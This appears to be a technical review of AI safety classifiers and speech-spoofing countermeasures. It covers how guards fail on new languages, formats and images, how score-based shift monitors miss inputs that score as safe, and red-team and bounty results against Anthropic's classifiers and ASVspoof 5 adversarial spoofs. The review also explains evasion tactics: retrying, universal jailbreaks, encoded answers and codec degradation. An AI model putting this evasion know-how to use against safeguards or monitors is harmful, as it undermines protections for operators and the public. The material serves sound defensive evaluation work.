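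Accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on others, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. At a fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, a similar collection. It also flagged about 17% of the harmless business emails from the company Enron when its training data did not include them. A probe on Llama caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents, but a probe on the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

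The gap may arise partly because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A probe that recognises the format of an Enron email can label it harmless without learning anything about attacks. Fomin found that a simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's activations 89% of the time. But datasets with both kinds of prompt also showed large gaps, and removing 14 suspicious features hardly changed the AUC because other features took their place. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

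#### New languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models in ten African languages. First, 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries wrote questions meant to provoke harmful answers. Language models turned these questions into safety policies and conversations that either followed or broke those policies, and Google Translate produced the African-language versions. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

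| Guard model | All in English | African conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

When the policy was also in an African language, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard's score fell far more than the smaller version's, so size alone did not prevent the drop. The score of PolyGuard, which was built for many languages, did not fall, but it was low to begin with. Translation errors may account for some of the drops. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded poor translations, but native speakers checked samples in only four of the languages.

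Training in more languages can help. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a small guard, trained on multilingual data, that had an F1 score of 0.861 on both an outside multilingual test and its developers' own. Both tests were translated from English, so they may not cover harms that people express differently in other languages.

#### New formats and longer prompts

Guards can also perform worse when the format changes. In *UniGuard* (2026), a guard specialized for records of AI agents' actions did best on that task but was weaker at applying written policies. A guard specialized for policies showed the opposite pattern. The UniGuard model, trained on several formats, did reasonably well on both tasks.

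Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Suppose a probe averages its scores over all tokens, and a prompt has ten harmful tokens that score 5 and ten harmless ones that score −1. The average is 2, and the probe flags the prompt. If the same ten harmful tokens appear among 990 harmless ones, the average is −0.94 and the probe misses them. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected instead takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute a harmful passage. They avoided training on long prompts because it would have cost more than ten times as much, but they found that the probe needed varied training data as well as a better design.

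Developers can make a classifier less reliable on unfamiliar data by choosing the version that scores best on familiar data. *Baszta* (2026) reports two changes to a Polish safety classifier that each raised its score on validation data similar to its training data but lowered its score on unfamiliar data.

### Image classifiers and newer generators

New image generators can produce kinds of harm that older filters were not built to recognise, such as clear diagrams of dangerous procedures and convincing fake documents. These images need not contain nudity or violence. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested safety classifiers on 500 such images, which human reviewers had confirmed as harmful, and on 200 harmless images of similar types.

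| Classifier | What it receives | Harmful images caught |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Image | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Image | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Image | 14.6% |
| ImageGuard | Image | 20.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Prompt and image | 43.0% |
| Shieldstral | Image | 44.0% |

These low figures partly reflect a change in what counts as harm. A filter built to find pornography was not designed to catch forged certificates, but an operator who relies on it is still unprotected. Giving Llama Guard 4 the prompt as well as the image nearly tripled the share it caught, for the same reason that an exchange classifier does better than one that receives only the answer. Zhu and colleagues also had the general model GPT-5.4 check separately for each element of five harmful uses. It caught 90.8% of the harmful images and flagged none of the 200 harmless ones, though with that sample size the true false-reject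 rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

Older filters can perform poorly even on familiar categories. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), three safety checkers labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. Their labels matched those of human judges on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images.

Detectors that separate AI-generated images from photographs are closer to speech countermeasures. *SSAFE* (2026) tested such detectors on the output of 28 recent generators and on photographs from modern smartphones and image websites. A detector trained on images from 35 generation methods caught every GPT-Image-1 image but accepted only 29.7% of the real photographs. When trained on a carefully selected set a fifth of the size, covering only eight methods, the detector accepted 98.3% of the photographs and caught 94.2% of the GPT-Image-1 images. Training on more kinds of fakes is therefore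 not enough if the detector doesn't also learn what genuine material now looks like.

### Can an operator tell when the traffic has changed?

Checking for higher error rates directly requires correct labels, which live traffic doesn't come with. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that needs only the classifier's scores. The monitor stores 100 or 200 early scores as a reference and continually compares the same number of recent scores with them. The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

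$$D = \max_x\left|F_{\text{recent}}(x)-F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. If 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.1, then $D$ is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds a limit, which Leong set by running the monitor on ordinary traffic.

Leong tested four classifiers on streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream that had no change. In the other runs, it raised a false alarm before the change, on the matching stream, or both. With the shorter window, the monitor took about 40 prompts on average to raise an alarm.

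But most of the new prompts were harmful and all the earlier ones were harmless, so an alarm could mean that the classifier was correctly giving harmful prompts high scores. The experiment measured how well the monitor detects a change in scores, which can happen without a loss of accuracy. The false alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong varied the traffic by adding harmless coding questions, creative writing and long conversations. Using similarly mixed traffic to set the alarm limit lowered the rate to 2.6%.

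A simple calculation shows what such a monitor can't detect. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of recent traffic is new, with scores distributed as $G$, and the rest is unchanged. Apart from random variation,

$$F_{\text{recent}}-F_{\text{reference}}=\varepsilon\,(G-F_{\text{reference}}),$$

so $D$ can't be larger than $\varepsilon$. In Leong's simulations, new material had to make up about 20% of the traffic before this monitor detected it 80% of the time. A method that adds up small deviations over a longer period managed with 4%, after about 930 prompts. In the earlier example of weapons-related questions, only one exchange in 100,000 was harmful. Even a hundredfold increase would bring the share to just 0.1%.

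The formula also explains why the monitor misses harmful inputs that score as safe. Their scores have the same distribution as those of harmless traffic, so $G$ equals $F_{\text{reference}}$ and $D$ stays near zero however common they become. Leong tested this with 22 harmful prompts altered to fool one of the classifiers. Most scored about 0.01, like ordinary harmless prompts, and the monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. The calculation doesn't depend on there being an attacker, so the monitor would also miss fakes from a new synthesiser that happened to score as genuine speech.

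A monitor could compare the classifier's internal representations of the inputs instead of its scores. Leong's version detected the change in all 120 streams tested, and it could in principle respond to new material that leaves the scores unchanged. But it too shows only that the traffic has changed. The correct labels can also change while the inputs stay the same, for instance when a harmless phrase becomes a code word. *Available Guardrails* (2026) simulated such changes, and its monitoring detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks.

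Human reviewers could label a random sample of the traffic that gets through, but false accepts may be too rare to find this way. Filter A in the earlier example let through five harmful answers among roughly 10 million exchanges a day, so a reviewer would have to read about 2 million exchanges to find one. Creating test cases whenever something changes takes far less work. Operators can run a new synthesiser's fakes through the countermeasure or translate known harmful requests into a new language. This measures false accepts directly, but only for changes the operator has noticed or thought of.

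## How well do classifiers withstand deliberate evasion?

Besides the accidental errors caused by a new synthesiser or an unfamiliar language, a classifier faces attackers who look for errors on purpose. Its average error rate is a poor guide to how soon they will find one, because the average comes from a fixed set of attacks, each tried once. An attacker who fails can try again, change whatever seems to have caused the block, and keep using anything that works.

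Retrying makes a large difference even if the attacker learns nothing. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

About 1.4% of a fixed set of attacks got past the probe that Cunningham and colleagues built. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least once in 50 attempts, and a 99% chance in about 330.

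Real attempts are not independent, which can help either side. Variants of a trick that the classifier reliably catches will keep failing, while a trick that it reliably misses will keep working. Two classifiers that each miss 1.4% of the attacks in the same test set get the same score, but they can differ in how much effort it takes to evade them repeatedly. If one misses any attack 1.4% of the time, at random, an attacker can get past it by retrying, but has to do so again for each new question. If the other always misses one particular strategy and catches everything else, the attacker has to find that strategy only once and can then get an answer to every question.

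### Adversarial speech in ASVspoof 5

Seven of the sixteen attacks in ASVspoof 5's evaluation data were adversarial, made by further processing ordinary synthetic or converted speech. Three targeted the countermeasure, three targeted the speaker verifier, and one combined both kinds of processing.

Wang and colleagues explain that the attackers tuned their synthesisers and voice converters against stand-in verifiers and countermeasures that the organisers had trained, without access to the detectors that teams later entered. The teams then scored a fixed set of recordings. The results therefore show how well evasion carries over to a detector the attacker has never queried, but not what an attacker could do with feedback from that detector.

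Three teams published results for each attack. *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection* (Ali, Subramani and Malik, 2024) used an AASIST detector with no pretrained speech model. Chen and colleagues entered one system without pretrained models and one with them. *ASASVIcomtech* (Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues, 2024) combined detectors built on wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. The table's first three columns of figures give the minimum detection cost, which is 1 with no countermeasure, and the last gives the equal error rate (EER).

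| Spoof | Ali, not pretrained | Chen, not pretrained | Chen, pretrained | Martín-Doñas, pretrained (EER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesiser 1 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.011 | 0.7% |
| … aimed at countermeasure | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.050 | 2.6% |
| … aimed at both | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.082 | 4.5% |
| Synthesiser 2 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.025 | 1.8% |
| … aimed at verifier | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.078 | 5.9% |
| Voice converter 1 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.029 | 1.3% |
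| … aimed at verifier | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.095 | 5.5% |
| Voice converter 2 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.017 | 1.0% |
| … aimed at verifier | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.073 | 5.0% |

Processing aimed at the countermeasure doubled the detection cost for Ali and colleagues' system, and adding processing aimed at the verifier made their detector useless at any threshold. For the system that Chen and colleagues built without pretrained models, processing aimed at the countermeasure slightly lowered the detection cost. The organisers' stand-in detectors included AASIST, so the attackers had practised on the design that Ali and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues also used AASIST, but they averaged its output with that of other networks and trained on extra fakes they had made. We can't tell from the table which of these differences protected their system.

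Adversarial attacks did much less damage to systems built on pretrained models. The highest cost for any adversarial attack fell from 0.44 with Chen and colleagues' first system to 0.095 with their pretrained one. Wang and colleagues also found that, across the better half of all entries, pretraining greatly narrowed the gap between adversarial and ordinary spoofs, though the adversarial ones generally remained harder to detect.

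In both pretrained columns, processing with a single target still multiplied the error measure by three to five, and the combined processing multiplied it by six to eight. This increase matters if an attacker can retry, because a spoof that passes 1% of the time needs about 69 independent attempts for an even chance of success, while one that passes 5% of the time needs 14.

#### Attacks aimed at the other component

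Processing designed to fool a speaker verifier should harm a countermeasure less than processing designed to fool the countermeasure itself. Wang and colleagues found that, among systems without pretrained models, processing aimed at countermeasures raised detection cost substantially, while processing aimed at verifiers raised it less. The best of these systems even did better on the versions aimed at verifiers. However, when the organisers scored countermeasure and verifier together, processing aimed at verifiers raised the median cost by more than 0.1.

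The pretrained systems in the table show the opposite. For Martín-Doñas and colleagues, processing aimed at the verifier added about four percentage points to the EER in each of three cases, while processing aimed at the countermeasure added about two. The comparison is rough because the underlying spoofs differ, but Chen and colleagues' pretrained system shows the same tendency. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes a newer system that checks the speaker's identity and the authenticity of the speech together. Six of the seven adversarial attacks were among those it handled worst. The paper suggests that such processing may remove reliable traces of synthesis or add cues that overlap with those that identify a speaker. If so, a designer can't assume that an attack on one component will leave the other unaffected.

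Compression made evasion easier. One narrowband codec raised the equal error rate (EER) of Martín-Doñas and colleagues' system from 0.4% to 12.5% on the verifier-aimed version of voice converter 1, and from 0.05% to 2.0% on the unprocessed version. An attacker who calls over a poor line may get this advantage without any extra effort.

YourTTS, which is not adversarial, was again the hardest spoof for both pretrained systems. Chen and colleagues' system had a cost of 0.22 on YourTTS, compared with 0.075 on all sixteen attacks pooled, and Martín-Doñas and colleagues' system had an EER of 16.1%, compared with 5.0% pooled. An attacker who could try all sixteen would settle on YourTTS, and against that attacker both systems would perform about three times worse than their pooled results suggest.

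### The 2025 test of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic let attackers work against its actual classifiers and learn from each refusal. For the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, including some experienced red-teamers, through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws. The researchers offered participants up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

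The reason for looking for universal jailbreaks rather than single bad answers is that a novice building a weapon with a chatbot's help would need specific answers at most of the many steps. A novice also can't recognise a wrong answer, so the jailbreak has to work reliably. The argument is weaker for a trained chemist who lacks one step, since a single good answer might be enough.

Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. When the graders required about the same detail as an unguarded model, the best attempt got six answers. Participants extracted some harmful information, but Sharma and colleagues concluded that no one had found a universal jailbreak.

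If successes arrived at a steady rate, 4,720 hours without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 1,600 hours. Ten people working full time would put in 1,600 hours in four weeks. This bound applies only to people like the participants, with similar tools and rewards.

It also applies only to a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical as a product. Sharma and colleagues tested the later, usable version with automated attacks. Anthropic reports that 86% of these attacks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. At 4.4%, an attacker whose attempts were independent would have about an even chance of at least one success in 16 tries. In a later summary, Anthropic mentions one universal jailbreak that someone found in a bug bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers, presumably in a separate round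 from the one Sharma and colleagues describe.

### Four systems and 21 serious failures

Cunningham and colleagues report on human attacks against four successive systems, in which the attackers tried to get answers to eight questions. A language model graded each answer against a rubric of key elements compiled from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as that model's.

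An attack is a high-risk vulnerability if it gets harmful answers, by this standard, to at least six of the eight questions. Because that is most of the set, any such attack is a universal jailbreak in the usual sense. In their results, however, Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for attacks that get harmful answers to all eight. Their finding that nobody discovered a universal jailbreak for the final system therefore does not rule out an attack that succeeded on six or seven.

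| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval for the rate | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0 |
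| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0 |

Every system except the last-generation one evaluates an answer together with its prompt. The cascade uses a small classifier to select which exchanges a larger one should check, and the production system uses a probe for that first step.

### What one failure in 198,000 queries can establish

Cunningham and colleagues call the production system the most robust of the four. It has the lowest rate in the table, but that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single failure.

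The intervals in the table come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare, independent events to expect when their average number is $\lambda$. For a count of one, the upper limit is the value of $\lambda$ at which a count of one or zero would have only a 2.5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)=0.025, \qquad \lambda \approx 5.57.$$

The lower limit is the value at which a count of one or more would have a 2.5% chance:

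$$1-e^{-\lambda}=0.025, \qquad \lambda \approx 0.025.$$

Dividing both limits by 198,000 queries gives a range of 0.1 to 28.1 failures per million queries. The last-generation system's measured rate of 18.7 is well within that range.

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two rates differ, so a direct comparison is better. The two tests together had 14 failures in 893,000 queries. If both systems had the same true rate, each failure would have had a chance of 198/893, or about 22%, of falling in the production system's test. The chance that at most one of the 14 fell there is

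$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15.$$

A result this favourable to the production system would turn up about 15% of the time even if its failure rate were no lower than the old rate. The data are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from under 1% of the old rate to 1.8 times it. The test was also too short to show much. If attackers had found nothing in 198,000 queries, the chance of such a result without any improvement would still have been about 4%. With one failure, the test would have needed about 293,000 queries to bring that chance down to 5%.

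The evidence for the other improvements is similar. The same calculation gives 25% for the exchange classifier against the last generation and 11% for the cascade. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If the true failure rates were equal, a difference at least that large from 13 in 695,000 would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is modest evidence that judging the answer together with the prompt helps, and it is weaker than it looks because the systems were pooled only after the counts were known.

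All these figures assume that failures are independent. If a few participants found most of the 13 failures by varying the same idea, the true uncertainty is larger.

### Changes between the tests

The attackers' task changed along with the classifiers. For the cascade and the production system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions. They gave participants the old questions and their rubrics to practise on, which improved the submissions. They raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers, and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Participants no longer had to spend limited credits on their queries.

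Some of these changes should have made failures more frequent by making attackers better prepared and better paid. Free queries could have lowered the measured rate, because participants with unlimited access can send many careless queries, which reduce the number of failures per query without making the classifier any stronger. Lower rewards for partial attacks may have led some people to abandon an attack that worked on six questions. Together, the changes could have raised or lowered the measured rate.

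The way queries were counted adds a further complication. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who used the programme as free access to a chatbot. This rule would also have excluded a skilled attacker who seldom triggered a refusal, and how often that happens depends on the classifier under test.

The cascade and the production system are the fairest pair to compare because they faced the same revised rules. The cascade's count is 5 in 569,000, and the production system's is 1 in 198,000. If their true rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the production system would occur about half the time, so these counts provide no real evidence that it is more robust. They are consistent with the more limited conclusion that replacing the first-stage classifier with a probe, which cut the compute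 needed to run the safeguards about eightfold, did not cause a large loss of robustness.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's text much more easily than its internal activations. This is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because attackers faced the probe and the external classifier together.

### Hours as a measure of effort

The time needed to develop a jailbreak is a natural measure of how well a classifier resists attack, though it is less precise than it seems. On the last-generation system, the four attacks that obtained answers to all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to develop, according to the people who made them. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took 33 hours on average, and the one in the production system took 30.

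By this measure, the production system seems no stronger than the cascade and much weaker than the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues instead compare the shortest time to any high-risk vulnerability, which was longest for the production system. But the shortest of 13 times will usually be shorter than a single time, even if all of them come from the same distribution. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution, the shortest of 13 would on average be a thirteenth of the mean. Part of the production system's lead on this measure is therefore due to its having only one failure.

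The times also exclude participants who failed. Participants spent about 1,736 hours in total on the production system, so the successful attacker's 30 hours were less than 2% of the effort. A developer needs the total to estimate how soon anyone will break the system. With one success, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours, or from about eight weeks to more than thirty years of full-time work for one person.

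The result of an evasion test depends at least as much on who the attackers are as on how long they work. In 569,000 queries, nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on the cascade that elicited answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore reflected the participants' limits as well as the classifiers' strength. The production system has had about a third as many queries, so the absence of a universal jailbreak there is weaker evidence than it was for the cascade.

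Outside testing could help fill this gap. The UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation FAR.AI all attacked versions of the system. Cunningham and colleagues thank these testers but do not report what they found, so the published counts and hours all come from Anthropic's own programme.

The first person to break a classifier may need many hours to find a working strategy, but someone who is given that strategy may need only minutes. Once a strategy has been found, protection depends on how quickly the developer learns of it and retrains the classifier. A system that takes 30 hours to break and a day to repair could be safer than one that takes 100 hours to break and stays broken for months.

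### What evasion costs the attacker

An attack that gets past the classifier may still produce a poor answer, because attackers often evade detection by making the model work in an awkward way, which leaves it less able to solve the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly under normal conditions, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another.

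Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The more damaging attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other removed about half. A novice who used the more damaging attack would be relying on a model that does little better than chance on hard science questions, and would have no way to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

This loss protects against misuse in a way that the count of high-risk vulnerabilities may not reflect. The rubric checks only whether an answer contains the expected elements, and an answer could mention most of them and still contain a mistake that ruins the result. Some attacks that count as failures of the classifier might therefore be of little practical use.

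Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless warn against relying on this loss of ability. The loss differed by 17 percentage points between the two attacks, and they infer that attackers can probably develop methods that preserve more of the model's ability. In both attacks, a reader could decode the disguised answer without the prompt. The researchers did not measure the loss from codes that make sense only alongside the prompt, which are the kind that exchange classifiers are meant to catch. That loss may be very small if the code only replaces a few chemical names with innocent words.

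A multiple-choice test is also an imperfect stand-in for the task an attacker wants done. Errors can build up over a long set of instructions, which would make the loss of capability larger than the test measures, but an attacker can recover some of that loss by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. The loss is also relative to what the model can normally do. If a future model is much more capable, an attack that halves its advantage over guessing could still leave the attacker with better answers than today's models give without any attack.

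## How much does a second layer of checking add?

An attacker who gets past one classifier still has to get past any check behind it. How much protection an extra check adds depends on how the two decisions combine and whether the checks tend to make the same mistakes.

### Either check can reject, or both must agree

In one arrangement, every item goes through both checks and either can reject it. The telephone bank works this way when it accepts a caller only if both the countermeasure and the speaker verifier accept them. A harmful item gets through only if both checks accept it, so false accepts fall. But false rejects rise, because a mistake by either check is enough to block a harmless item. If each check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless items, the pair can block up to 2%.

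A cascade runs a check that takes little compute on every answer and passes the suspicious ones to a second check, which takes more compute and decides whether to block them. Suppose the first check flags 98% of harmful answers and the second confirms 95% of those it receives. The cascade then catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, of harmful answers. The second check can't catch the 2% that the first one misses. Suppose also that the first check flags 5% of harmless answers and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those. The cascade then blocks only 0.05% of harmless answers, and the second check runs on about one answer in twenty.

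With fixed thresholds, a cascade of this kind never catches more than the check that takes more computation would catch if it ran on all traffic. The cascade uses less computation and produces fewer false rejects, so a developer can use a larger model or a lower blocking threshold.

### When both checks make the same mistake

Take two checks that each let through 5% of harmful items, where either can reject. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of harmful items. Real checks often fail on the same items. If $p$ is the miss rate of each check and $r$ is the correlation between their misses, then

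$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + r\,p\,(1-p).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the pair lets through 2.6%, about ten times as much as independent checks would. The formula implies that each check catches a share $(1-r)(1-p)$ of what the other lets through. The last column of the table assumes that each check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless items and that these errors have the same correlation.

| Correlation | Harmful items both checks miss | Share of one check's misses that the other catches | Harmless items blocked |
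|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 1.0% |

Lowering the threshold of a single check can achieve part of this gain, since it also reduces false accepts while increasing false rejects. The imaginary bell-curve filter from earlier misses about 9% of harmful answers when it blocks 1% of harmless ones. Two such filters with a correlation of 0.5 would together miss 4.8% of harmful answers and block 1.5% of harmless ones. One filter with its threshold lowered to block 1.5% would miss 6.6%, so the improvement due to the second filter is from 6.6% to 4.8%. Most of the value of a second filter comes from its errors being independent of the first's. If they were independent, the two filters would miss 0.8% and block 2%, while a single filter blocking 2% would miss 5.2%.

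Shared training data or a shared pretrained model can make errors overlap, as with the twelve speech detectors that Chen and colleagues built on wav2vec 2.0. Errors can also overlap when two checks have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder for any check. Suppose each check misses 1% of easy attacks, which make up 95% of the total, and 81% of hard attacks, which make up the other 5%. Each check then misses 5% of attacks overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss the same 3.3% of attacks, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.64 between their errors.

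A correlation measured on a fixed set of attacks probably also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker who can retry will discard whatever either check catches and keep working on what gets past both.

Overlapping misses do less damage in a cascade, because an item that both checks would miss counts as only one miss. Overlapping false rejects do more damage. If both checks tend to make errors on the same chemistry questions, the second check might confirm 20% of the first check's false alarms instead of 1%. The cascade in the earlier example would then block 1% of harmless answers instead of 0.05%.

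### Why speech researchers began to score the whole system

The first two ASVspoof challenges ranked countermeasures by their equal error rates (EERs) when tested on their own, with no speaker verifier. This let researchers take part without knowing anything about speaker verification. But a bank needs the countermeasure and the verifier to work well together, and when the countermeasure rejects a genuine customer, the verifier can't undo the error.

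The paper *t-DCF* therefore proposed a tandem detection cost function, which extends the usual cost function to both components and all three kinds of trial. With one cost for each kind of error, it is

$$\text{t-DCF} = C_{fr}\,\pi_{\text{tar}}\,[c+(1-c)\,v] + C_{fa}\,\pi_{\text{non}}\,(1-c)\,u + C_{fa}\,\pi_{\text{spoof}}\,a\,w.$$

The three $\pi$ terms are the assumed shares of customers, impostors and spoofs. The countermeasure rejects a share $c$ of genuine speech and accepts a share $a$ of spoofs. The verifier rejects a share $v$ of customers and accepts a share $u$ of impostors and a share $w$ of spoofs. The first term counts customers, whom either component can reject. The other two count impostors and spoofs, which have to pass both.

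Suppose the countermeasure rejects 2% of genuine speech and accepts 5% of spoofs, while the verifier rejects 1% of customers and accepts 1% of other people and 99% of spoofs. A false reject costs 1, a false accept costs 10, and 99% of the calls that are not spoofs come from true customers. If one call in 100 is a spoof, adding the countermeasure cuts the average cost per call from 0.110 to 0.035. If only one in 1,000 is, adding it raises the cost from 0.021 to 0.031, because the bank turns away another 2% of its customers to stop a rare attack. The countermeasure would need a more lenient threshold at that lower spoofing rate.

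*t-DCF* applied the measure to ten leading entries from the 2015 challenge, all paired with the same verifier. The table shows three of them, with the countermeasure's threshold chosen afterwards to give the lowest cost.

| Countermeasure | EER alone | Cost, 1 spoof in 1,000 | Cost, 1 in 100 | Cost, 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.1709 | 0.2146 | 0.4061 |
| A | 1.57% | 0.1665 | 0.1696 | 0.1735 |
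| B | 2.55% | 0.1661 | 0.1670 | 0.1684 |
| D | 3.65% | 0.1662 | 0.1677 | 0.1718 |
| Perfect | 0% | 0.1660 | 0.1653 | 0.1601 |

System A had the lowest EER, but B and D both gave a combined system with a lower cost at every base rate. The differences look small because most of the remaining cost comes from the verifier. Even with a perfect countermeasure, the cost would be about 0.16. When one attempt in 20 is a spoof, B's cost above that floor is 38% lower than A's. In the 2017 challenge, however, the countermeasure with the lowest EER also gave the best combined system.

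With the verifier fixed, the formula reduces to a constant plus a weighted sum of the countermeasure's two error rates. The reversal between A and B therefore has the same cause as the earlier cases where a system with a lower EER did worse at another threshold. It doesn't show that B was better at catching the spoofs that fooled the verifier. The t-DCF can't measure that, because it multiplies the two components' overall error rates as if their errors were independent. If the countermeasure accepts 5% of spoofs and the verifier accepts half, the formula counts 2.5% as getting through both. The true figure could be as high as 5% if the spoofs that sound most human are also the best imitations of the customer.

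The t-DCF also needs a separate score from each component, which some newer systems don't produce. *a-DCF* (Shim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) proposes an architecture-agnostic version that needs only the system's final score. It weights the rates at which the whole system rejects customers, accepts other people and accepts spoofs, so it makes no assumption about independence. A value of 1 means the system is no better than accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, whichever has the lower weighted error. *t-EER* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that needs no error weights or base rates. This measure, the concurrent t-EER, is the error rate at the one pair of thresholds where all three rates are equal. Shim and colleagues object that it still requires two scores and, like any EER, can't be adapted to a particular use.

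Shim and colleagues also showed that performance depends heavily on how the components are combined. They joined one verifier and one countermeasure in a cascade, where the first component decides only whether a recording goes on to the second, which supplies the final score. With a lenient verifier first, the a-DCF was 0.43, because the verifier let other speakers through and the countermeasure then accepted them because their speech was genuine. A stricter threshold for the verifier lowered the a-DCF to 0.051, and putting the countermeasure first lowered it to about 0.04.

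### Combined systems in ASVspoof 5

The second track of ASVspoof 5 tested complete systems on all three kinds of trial. Wang and colleagues ranked them by minimum a-DCF. The best system restricted to the challenge's approved data scored 0.28. Among systems allowed to use pretrained models, the best scored 0.07 and the next four scored between 0.11 and 0.14.

The challenge's score weighted the rate of rejected customers by about 1.58, accepted impostors by 0.16 and accepted spoofs by 0.84. If all three error rates were equal, each would be about 11% at a score of 0.28 and about 2.7% at 0.07. These are best cases, since the organisers chose each threshold after the test. They also left out recordings that had passed through Encodec, the codec on which stand-alone countermeasures did worst.

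The same team won both conditions, both times with twelve countermeasures and a single verifier. Other leading teams also used several countermeasures per verifier. Wang and colleagues infer that there was more to gain from detecting spoofs than from recognising speakers.

The teams combined their scores in different ways. One took the lower of the verifier's score and the countermeasure's, so either component could reject a caller. Another raised the countermeasure's score to the thousandth power before multiplying it by the verifier's. If the countermeasure's score lies between 0 and 1, this turns 0.999 into 0.37 and 0.99 into 0.00004, so even slight doubt about whether the speech is genuine can bring the combined score close to zero.

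### What Anthropic's cascade saves

Anthropic's first cascade consisted of two exchange classifiers, the second of which took about three times as much compute to run as the first. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first classifier passed about 10% of traffic to the second. If one run of the second classifier counts as 1 unit of compute, an average exchange used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first classifier accounted for 77% of that because it ran on every exchange.

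Replacing the first-stage classifier with a probe removes nearly all of this 77%. In the production system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so an average exchange takes about 0.055 times the compute of one run of the second-stage classifier, roughly an eighth of what it took with the first-stage classifier. The production system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier that Anthropic used before the cascades. Layering accounts for only part of that reduction, because a newer version of the second-stage classifier already used about a third of the compute by itself.

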